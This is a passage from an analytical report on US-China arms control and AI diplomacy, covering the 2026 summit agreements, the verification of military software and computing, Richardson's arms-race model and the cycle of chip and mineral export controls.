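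| Chance of catching a cheat in time (*c*) | How likely B's restraint must be before A holds back |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 41% |

If inspections are very good, A should hold back even if it thinks B will probably cheat, but if they are mediocre, A should hold back only if it trusts B a great deal.

### Which agreements covered China?

| Agreement | What it does or did | Covers China? | Status in December 2026 |
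|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Limited missile defenses | No | The United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | No | Ended in August 2019 |
| New START (2010) | Limited long-range nuclear forces | No | Term ended in February 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Bans chemical weapons, with international inspections | Yes | In force |
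| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (1998) | Provides for regular talks on safety at sea and in the air | Yes | Talks under way again |
| Defense telephone link (2008) | Connects the two defense ministries | Yes | Works if both sides answer |
| Two memoranda (2014) | Cover notice of major military activities and rules for encounters | Yes | Still in use, but not binding |

China has joined the main treaties on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and outer space. But it has never agreed with the United States to limit its missiles, ships or aircraft.

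The treaties China stayed out of still affected it. The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, but the Trump administration also complained that China was free to build what the treaty forbade. Admiral Harry Harris, who then led American forces in the Pacific, had told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's land-based missile force would break the treaty if China were a member. In April 2024 the US Army took a new launcher to the northern Philippines. It can fire Tomahawk missiles about 1,600 kilometers, far enough to hit the Chinese coast. For three decades the INF Treaty had barred the United States from deploying such missiles on land, which gave China some protection without limiting its own missiles.

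New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

A successor treaty would be harder to write because China's arsenal is growing. The Department of War estimates that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024 and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has refused to join talks with the United States and Russia on the ground that each has several times as many warheads. Even if China agreed to talks, the three countries might have incompatible demands. Some American strategists want the United States to have as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia has always insisted on equality with the United States. Both demands can be met only if China has no warheads. The treaty would work only if one of the three accepted less, or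 if they stopped measuring their security by matching warhead numbers.

### Channels that China switches off

On August 5, 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan, China canceled calls between the two countries' regional military commanders, the annual meeting of their defense policy officials, and their military talks on maritime safety. The telephone link between the two militaries remained, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused to take a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin.

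Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks in November 2023. Defense officials met in Washington in January 2024, and the maritime talks resumed in April. But talks between the two countries were still easily interrupted. In July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control after a single round because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. In November, China's defense minister declined to meet US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. In *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, Robertson (2024) called this the first such breakdown in a year.

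The two governments want different things from these channels. Washington wants them to prevent accidents and considers them most useful when relations are worst. Beijing treats contact as a reward that it can withhold. More seriously, it objects that rules for safe encounters make it safer for the United States to patrol near China's coast. If danger discourages those patrols, Beijing has a reason to keep them dangerous, because it wants them to end. But the patrols have continued for decades, and Chinese crews share the danger. In 2001, a Chinese pilot died when his fighter hit an American surveillance plane.

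The rules seem to have had a limited effect. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to the fall of 2023, more than in the previous decade, although the 2014 rules applied throughout. American officials reported fewer after Biden and Xi met that November. The rules hadn't changed, so Chinese pilots had probably received new instructions.

### AI talks before 2026

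Before 2026, the official US-China record on AI consisted of one meeting and one sentence. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They held no second round while Biden was president.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, since neither was planning to hand that decision to a computer, and they set up no way to verify compliance. However, both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting, in almost the same words. Matching public statements are a low standard for an agreement, but a useful one for judging what came later.

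### The September summit

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI entered the September summit through the trade talks. According to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the teams discussed AI during economic consultations shortly before Xi's visit. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent, the American treasury secretary, used those meetings to press for a channel for AI incidents.

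The two governments then announced the results in separate texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side.

| | American text, September 25 | Chinese text, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
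| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts are nearly identical in substance, which makes this agreement better documented than most. The difference in name comes from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls all AI "super intelligence". The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese text does not use it. Researchers mostly reserve the word for AI far beyond today's, and under that definition the incident channel would not yet cover any existing system. Both governments evidently mean AI in general, but officials in the 2040s may not remember why the American text uses the word.

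A bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear what would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An incident could be a military drone that fires by mistake, a company's model that breaks into a power grid, or an experiment that gets out of a laboratory. The right person to call differs in each case, and only the first is obviously a military matter. A government might also not want to report the third, because that would reveal how far its research had advanced.

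As a result of the summit, the two countries' armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that the Chinese statement gave few details and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working groups as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

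### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

On November 10, before leaving for China, Bessent described his hopes for the AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Comparing test methods would be a modest step forward because it would give each government some idea of what the other considers dangerous.

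Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached a more ambitious agreement, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes two versions of it from the interview. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

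The first half of the first version would require a person to take part each time a drone picked out a truck, which neither military is likely to accept. The second version would let software choose every target once a president had ordered an invasion. It would forbid a machine that starts a war or retaliates by itself, but even Perimeter, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear strike after the country's leaders were dead, left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

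China's official accounts do not confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is a statement by Xi, not an agreement, and it does not mention the armed forces. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a longer report in Chinese, contains the same sentence. The agreement it lists is to draw up an action plan for the relationship. It also says that Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence", farm goods and energy, so it did not leave AI out of his side of the conversation.

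This agreement is weaker than the one reached in Lima in 2024, when both governments published the sentence about nuclear weapons. This time neither government has published a text, and the only detailed account comes from an American official who is not in charge of the military. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

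Bessent may have described the understanding in good faith. Xi may have said something in private close to what he said in public, and Bessent may have heard a general principle as a specific commitment. China may also be waiting to put the commitment in the action plan. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the two governments could publish agreed wording then. If neither does, the understanding should count for very little.

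In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips the same week.

### Do the new channels work?

There is no public sign that the AI incident channel is operating. The governments have not announced who would answer a message, whether it would be sent by telephone or in writing, or whether anyone has tested the channel. Xinhua's accounts of the Shenzhen meeting also don't mention a session of the AI dialogue, which both governments had promised to hold by the end of November. A session could have taken place without publicity, as part of the preparations for the summit.

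The military memorandum also appears to be unfinished. In mid-November, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the American administration were slowing the talks, though the two sides were trying to finish before the Shenzhen meeting. Xinhua's accounts of that meeting mention no signing. If the report is right, Washington caused this delay, which does not fit the usual American complaint that China avoids such agreements.

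The older military talks have fared better. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3 for the fourth working group on crisis communication. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) adds that they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The United States sent a Pentagon director for China policy, and China sent a senior colonel. Officials at that level can agree on procedures, but in a crisis they would have to wait for instructions, which on the Chinese side would probably come from the top leadership.

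From November 18 to 20, while the presidents were in Shenzhen, the two militaries held their maritime safety talks in Shanghai. They reviewed how well they had followed the 2014 encounter rules during the year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The published account does not give the result. Still, these officers go through particular incidents with the other side, which leaders seldom do.

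### The wider talks that both powers hold at arm's length

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21 to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

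The conference works by consensus, so any member, including the United States and China, can block the result. The rules it produces are usually weak, but the strongest armies have accepted them. In 1995 the same forum banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely, and both China and the United States later joined the ban. That ban was easier to agree on because such lasers were not very useful and everyone knew what they were, whereas autonomous weapons are useful and governments disagree about which weapons the term covers.

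The United States and China have both moved away from looser declarations on military AI. Both were among the more than 60 countries that endorsed a call for responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the document from the follow-up conference in Seoul in 2024, though the United States did. Neither country endorsed the document from the third conference, held in Spain in February 2026.

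Washington and Beijing also stayed out of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Six weeks earlier, the two governments had promised each other a channel for such alerts, so they evidently don't object to sharing them. They may prefer to deal with each other directly, which is quicker. But they have trouble keeping a telephone line open, and this approach leaves every other country dependent on them.

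### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

A missile silo takes months or years to build, stays in one place and shows up on satellite photographs. A country that wants to cheat by building a hundred more needs factories, trucks and workers, any of which may give it away. Software leaves no such trail, and two drones can look identical inside and out even if only one waits for a person's approval before attacking.

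Suppose two countries agreed to require human approval before a drone attacks, and one of them secretly altered 100 of its 1,000 drones to attack without it. If inspectors check 20 drones at random and can read the software perfectly, the chance that they find at least one altered drone is about 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. That would be as good as many missile inspections. But the owner could restore the approved software before the inspectors arrived and change it back an hour after they left, so the inspection would show only what the drones were running at the time.

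An inspector who studied a targeting program closely enough to confirm that it obeyed the rules would probably also learn how to fool it, so no army would allow the inspection. Missile inspections avoid this problem because inspectors can count warheads under a cover without learning how they work. Even if the program obeyed the rules, inspecting it wouldn't show whether the officer who approves each attack thinks about the decision or just presses a button.

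Tamper-resistant records could help a little. A weapon could log who approved each attack and when, and a government accused of a violation could show the log to a neutral party. This would help only after an attack, and only if the weapon's owner agreed to share the log. In the stag hunt model, *c* for a limit on military software is close to zero today, so each side would have to be almost certain that the other will cooperate before cooperating itself.

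### What could they check instead?

Chips and data centers are the most promising things to count, because they are physical and large AI models require them. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run can use perhaps 40 percent. A run of 10²⁶ operations, which is large but no longer exceptional, takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips working for 90 days. With cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts, as much as the homes in a small city, which makes such a site hard to hide.

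Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what AI chips are used to train in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the owner would keep records of how it was trained. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and check that the snapshots matched the records. If a country declared a million chips and used 32,000 of them for a forbidden training run, checking 100 chips would expose it about 96 percent of the time. Inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

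The first obstacle is political. China would have to declare chips it had smuggled, and the United States would have to let outsiders into its companies' most valuable buildings while trying to keep the same technology out of China. The second obstacle is that the method would become less effective over time. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 32,000 chips today would need 500 of the same chips in four years. A treaty for the 2040s would have to keep lowering its threshold until it covered ordinary offices. It would also cover only the training of large models, so it would miss the targeting programs that a drone can carry on a single chip.

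Rules for encounters between uncrewed vehicles would be easier to agree on and much easier to check. The 2014 rules assume that somebody is aboard to answer the radio. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew lifted an American underwater drone out of the South China Sea near the ship that operated it, and returned it five days later. The United States said that the drone had the same legal protection as a warship. New rules could settle whether drones have that protection, set minimum distances from crewed ships, and require each vehicle to send a signal identifying its owner. They would need no inspectors, because a ship's own cameras would record any violation. They would not limit how many drones either side had. The two sides already hold maritime safety talks to discuss such things, and in Shanghai they exchanged ideas for the 2027 meeting.

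Notification requires even less of each side. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce long-range missile tests in advance, and China and Russia made a similar agreement in 2009. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it gave Washington some notice in September 2024 before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. The two countries could also notify each other of exercises with large drone swarms, and of malfunctions. A warning that a drone has gone astray is hard to believe in a crisis, since an attacker would say the same thing. The owner could make it more convincing by giving the drone's position and permission to shoot it down.

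Rules for encounters and notification are worth more in the near term than a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the two militaries could start using them next year and would soon learn whether the other side followed them. Monitoring data centers deserves research now because the methods for counting warheads took decades to develop, though whether such monitoring can still work in the 2040s is conjecture.

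### Is "erosion" the right word?

Arms control between the United States and Russia has eroded. The two countries had limits, inspections and data exchanges on long-range nuclear weapons, and they lost the inspections first and the limits last. The United States and China had no such limits to lose, so it is misleading to describe their case as erosion. Their channels have opened and closed with the state of the relationship, and at the end of 2026 there are more of them than there were in 2022.

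The agreements that bind both countries are old and have little to do with AI. They prohibit both from making chemical or biological weapons and from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. A 1998 agreement commits the two countries to hold maritime talks, but not to reach any result. Everything they have added on AI is a promise that either president could drop without any formal process.

The new promises also depend on an unusual amount of contact between two men, who will have met four times in 2026 if the Miami meeting goes ahead. Neither is likely to be in power in the 2040s. The maritime talks have a better chance of lasting that long. They began under Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin, and China has suspended them and later returned, perhaps because they require so little of either side. If the AI channel acquires a permanent staff, regular tests and a list of what counts as an incident, it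 could last too. China would still tend to cut contact when it is angry, and no memorandum can prevent that.

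## How do investment, threat perception and weak institutions affect one another?

Many accounts of the US-China rivalry describe a loop in which one country's investment alarms the other, and that alarm justifies more investment and makes talks politically harder at home. Without talks, neither side corrects its worst-case estimates. When China cuts off talks in anger over Taiwan, for example, it also gives up a chance to check its other fears about the United States. Some of these links are much stronger than others, and each country also has reasons largely unrelated to its rival for building chips and drones.

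### How strong is each link?

Chinese investment alarms Americans even when it is civilian. In April 2026, as a House committee prepared to discuss bills on chip exports, CSET's McFaul and Bresnick published *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which described PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to help command a group of uncrewed vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick concluded that slowing China's commercial laboratories would also slow the PLA, so American officials have reason to worry about improvements in Chinese chatbots. But one PLA laboratory in their examples asked for only 16 Nvidia H100 chips, while a large training run needs tens of thousands, and they acknowledge that the documents don't show how many American chips the PLA uses.

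Alarm about China helps officials justify investment. The Trump administration, for example, titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. But officials who want a program for other reasons will also mention China, so a speech about China is weak evidence that alarm caused the spending.

Alarm also makes it harder to compromise. At a House hearing in July 2026, the Democrat Gregory Meeks complained that the Commerce Department had not blacklisted any Chinese companies since October. According to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, he said that President Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". The Republican Bill Huizenga was just as angry that Chinese companies might keep advanced chips they had obtained through loopholes. A president who eases controls to get an agreement can therefore expect attacks from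 both parties. Trump still met Xi three times in 2026, so the risk of such attacks does not rule out talks. Xi faces no hostile committees, but he might look weak if he continued talks as usual after an American arms sale to Taiwan.

Talks can correct a dangerous belief about the other side's immediate plans. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to tell him that none was coming. Talks do much less to correct estimates of capability. Satellites, rather than diplomacy, disproved the Cold War belief in a missile gap. A Chinese general is unlikely to explain how well his targeting software works, and the Americans might not believe him if he did.

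### Richardson's equations

A loop like this sounds as if it must keep going until something breaks. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who had driven ambulances in the First World War, worked out when it would and when it wouldn't. Let *x* be one country's level of arms and *y* its rival's. If the two countries are alike, Richardson's equations are:

change in *x* per year = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

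change in *y* per year = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

The coefficient *k* measures how strongly a country reacts to its rival's arms. The coefficient *a* measures how much the burden of its own arms discourages it from buying more. The constant *g*, for grievance, covers reasons to arm that do not depend on the rival's arms, such as wanting to control Taiwan.

When *x* equals *y*, both countries stop adding arms once *kx* − *ax* + *g* = 0, so each settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*). The earlier example of fear adding to the quarrel over Taiwan used this formula with *a* = 1. Richardson's equations also show how long the build-up takes, and that it has no limit if *k* is at least as large as *a*. The table uses *a* = 1 and *g* = 10 and starts both countries at 25.

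| Reaction to the rival (*k*) | After 10 years | After 20 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 72 | 90 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 240 | 824 | No limit |

Greater fear raises *k*. Institutions can lower *k*, for example by replacing a worst-case guess with a count, or lower *g* by settling a dispute. A small improvement in trust has a larger effect when fear is high. Suppose military talks lower *k* by 0.05. If *k* was 0.6, the final level falls from 25 to about 22. If *k* was 0.8, it falls from 50 to 40, a reduction more than three times as large. Military channels are therefore most useful when relations are bad, but China tends to close them at those times.

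Richardson's *k* is fixed, but in this loop more arms cause more alarm. If *k* is instead 0.6 plus 0.002 for each unit of the rival's arms, two countries that start with few arms settle at about 29 units each. If a shock pushes both above about 171, however, they keep arming without limit. A rivalry could therefore look stable for years until a war elsewhere or a sudden technical advance sets off a runaway arms race.

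These numbers are invented too. The model also combines submarines, chips and software into one quantity, treats two very different countries as alike, and leaves out wars and private investment. Richardson said that his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Governments sometimes do, and may hold back to get a deal.

The model has had mixed success with real budgets. Researchers who fitted similar equations to American and Soviet military spending often struggled to detect either country reacting to the other once they accounted for each country's own previous budget. The two countries may still have reacted to each other, because budgets that rise steadily together look much the same whether or not either country is responding to the other. Export controls are easier to study because governments announce them on a particular day and usually give reasons.

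### What caused the chip controls of 2022?

On September 16, 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change in the US approach to technology exports. He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" approach of staying only a couple of generations ahead, but for advanced chips he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*; passage quoted in full in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*).

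Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the department said China used such technology to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems and abuse human rights. An official also mentioned China's goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

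These concerns were long-standing, and the 2030 goal was already five years old when Washington imposed chip export controls in 2022. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) argues that the arrival of much better chips, above all Nvidia's H100, was a key factor in the timing. China's military modernization was a cause of the controls, but a new American chip influenced their timing more than anything China had just done.

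Sullivan's new standard also changed the reasons for tightening controls. A government that wants to stay two generations ahead has to react to its rival's progress, and *k* measures the strength of that reaction. If it wants the largest possible lead, it has a reason to tighten controls whatever the rival does, and that reason is part of *g*.

### Minerals for chips

China has responded mainly by restricting mineral exports, because it dominates the supply of several minerals that chip, magnet and weapons makers need. The table lists its main restrictions up to 2025 and what the United States or an ally did shortly before each one.

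| Chinese restriction | What had just happened | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for gallium and germanium, July 2023 | The Netherlands, under American pressure, restricted exports of chipmaking machines | 3 |
| Licenses for graphite, October 2023 | Washington tightened the 2022 chip controls | 3 |
| Licenses for antimony, August 2024 | No obvious trigger | |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, December 2024 | Washington restricted advanced memory chips and blacklisted 140 more organizations | 1 |
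| Licenses for tungsten and four other metals, February 2025 | New American tariffs took effect | 0 |
| Licenses for seven rare earths, April 2025 | Trump announced much larger tariffs | 2 |
| Much broader rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Washington extended its blacklist to subsidiaries | 10 |

Six of the seven Chinese restrictions came within ten days of a move by Washington or an ally. A ban announced the next day is plainly retaliation, though Washington acts against China so often that some of the other timing could be coincidence. China also copied the American method. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the October 2025 controls covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology.

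American export controls are harder to link to particular Chinese actions. Washington tightened its rules in October 2023 partly because Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip exports worldwide. Amid protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

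In this sequence, China's moves look more like reactions than America's do, although the United States was itself responding to years of Chinese military growth. A model in which both sides react in the same way is therefore wrong in an important respect. Retaliation also differs from arming out of fear, because a government that bans gallium exports may want to make the other side stop, and it can lift the ban as part of a deal.

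### Did the controls push China to make its own chips?

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes critics' prediction that the 2022 export controls would help Chinese chip designers. The critics argued that these designers could not win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and could not catch up because they had too few customers. Blocking Nvidia's sales would give them both customers and money.

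Rasser and Wolf agreed that the controls would increase Beijing's desire for self-reliance, but doubted that it could succeed quickly. They noted that China had set targets for its chip industry in 2015 and fallen well short. Beijing had therefore wanted its own chips for at least seven years before the controls, which is evidence that the controls did not create that desire. It had lacked buyers for those chips. By August 2026, Chinese-made chips had cornered the domestic market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The controls probably sped up an existing policy, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how many Nvidia chips China would otherwise have bought.

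In December 2025 the Trump administration eased American restrictions on chip sales by opening a way for China to buy Nvidia's H200, a better chip than the rules had allowed. If China were pursuing self-reliance mainly in response to those restrictions, easing them should have weakened that effort.

The US decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had little effect. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them. ByteDance and Tencent each had permission for up to 100,000, but by August each had received only about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside mainland China so that domestic chipmakers could grow. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that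 Nvidia still forecast no revenue from Chinese data centers.

In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne, and said that China was trying to build its own chip industry. Chinese companies still wanted American chips, and some were renting them in other countries, but their government was limiting what they could import.

Beijing may have done this to protect its industry, or because it expected Washington to reverse its policy again. It had reason to, since the Trump administration had blocked sales of another Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Either motive would have led to the same behavior. If Beijing acted out of fear of being cut off, reassurance works more slowly than Richardson's equations imply, because a country reacts to what its rival might do next year as well as to what its rival is doing now.

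### Why did Washington tighten the controls in November 2026?

The new American rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Data centers anywhere in the world now need a license for advanced American chips if they will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units on the department's scale of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 on that scale, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a large training run needs. Exporters also need licenses to send such chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

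Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad because they could not import them, so the rule was partly a response to how China had adapted to the 2022 controls. This feedback loop took four years, even though Rasser and Wolf had already pointed out in December 2022 that the controls did not stop Chinese companies from using computing services elsewhere.

A scandal explains the timing better. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after news that he had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China. US intelligence suspects her of being a Chinese spy, according to the New York Times. Megaspeed has said there is "no evidence" of illegal exports. The day after Huang resigned, Bessent publicly criticized the Commerce Department for its delay in restricting Megaspeed (Catalini and Rugaber,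 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*).

Two days later, the Commerce Department announced the new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule, unusually, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The department was apparently making clear that other parts of the government had taken over its job.

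In the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts called the scandal a pretext for something Washington had long wanted (*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), also called the rule "long-awaited" but saw the scandal as an influence on it. Both accounts can be right, because many officials already wanted the rule and the scandal weakened the department that had been holding it back.

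China threatened to retaliate the day after Washington unveiled the rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, it instead extended its November 2025 suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. The extension lasts only two months, compared with a year for the original suspension, but the shorter term was not a reaction to the American rule. China had already extended its pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls by two months on November 9, before the rule was unveiled.

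China kept up some pressure throughout. It still bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), and exporters still need licenses for the seven rare earths China restricted in April 2025, according to Global Rift. By early December China had not carried out its threat, so the fastest link in the earlier sequence had stopped working, at least for the moment.

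### Would the two countries invest this much anyway?

Most American investment in AI does not depend on China. The boom began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are building data centers mainly because they expect customers to pay to use them. The clearest Chinese surprise of these years came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a strong model that it seemed to have trained cheaply. Investors at first thought AI companies might need fewer chips and spend less, and Nvidia's shares lost almost $600 billion in value in a day.

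Industrial policy has several motives. Congress passed its chip subsidies in 2022 partly to compete with China, but also because a shortage of ordinary chips had halted production at car factories and because members wanted jobs in their districts. China wanted better chips and more robots even before the US export controls of 2022, partly to grow its economy and to make up for a shrinking workforce.

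Some people also gain from describing AI as a race. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that companies and politicians invoke the race to get safety rules removed, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". His examples include OpenAI's 2025 warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which supporters said was needed to avoid losing to China. Armed services and defense companies in both countries similarly benefit when the other country seems threatening.

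Abiri shows that these groups have a motive, but it is harder to show that they have changed policy. The ten-year ban failed when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. People also use the idea of a race to justify opposite policies. Officials cite the race when they stop Nvidia from selling to China, and Nvidia has cited it as a reason to sell, arguing that the United States will win if the world builds its AI on American chips. This flexibility probably helps groups get attention for what they already want. Abiri's case against racing also relies partly on the shrinking lead of American models over Chinese ones, which fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months but has since grown again.

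Purely commercial investment can still feed the loop, because the rival cannot easily tell it from military investment. A data center built for office software, for example, can make another country's generals want more drones. This may be the most important difference between AI and battleships. Suppose each country has 20 units of commercial AI that its rival counts as arms. Each then reacts to *y* + 20 instead of *y*, and the final level becomes (*g* + 20*k*)/(*a* − *k*). With *k* at 0.6, military arms settle at 55 instead of 25, though neither country has any new quarrel or built its commercial AI to threaten anyone.

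Each country's fear of the other explains its military programs and export controls better than it explains its total investment. Chinese military writers began paying serious attention to AI after the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy and AlphaGo, and American officials justify drone programs by pointing to China's larger forces. If the rivalry ended tomorrow, both countries would probably still spend enormous sums on AI and have many technologies their militaries could use if it resumed.

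### Do open channels cause calm?

China closed most of the military channels in August 2022, and Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023. If such channels restrain the rivalry in general, each government should have imposed fewer economic restrictions once the channels reopened. The counts in the table cover the seven Chinese mineral restrictions listed above and seven American controls. The American controls are those of October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and November 2026, the AI Diffusion Rule, the block on the H20 and the extension of the blacklist to subsidiaries.

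| | Channels mostly closed | Channels mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August 2022 to November 2023 | November 2023 to November 2026 |
| American technology controls | 2 | 5 |
| Chinese mineral restrictions | 2 | 5 |
| New restrictions per year | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The rate of new economic restrictions hardly changed. Someone else might count them differently, and the count includes one American rule that Washington never enforced. Talks between colonels are not meant to restrain trade ministries, and even with these caveats there is no sign that they do.

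The fall in risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft after November 2023 is more encouraging, but the channels may not have caused it. Both governments wanted to reduce tensions in late 2023, which could explain both the restored talks and the more careful flying. Similarly, anger over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan led China both to close the channels and to send more aircraft and ships around the island. Comparing calm periods with tense ones will therefore make any channel look useful, even if it has no effect.

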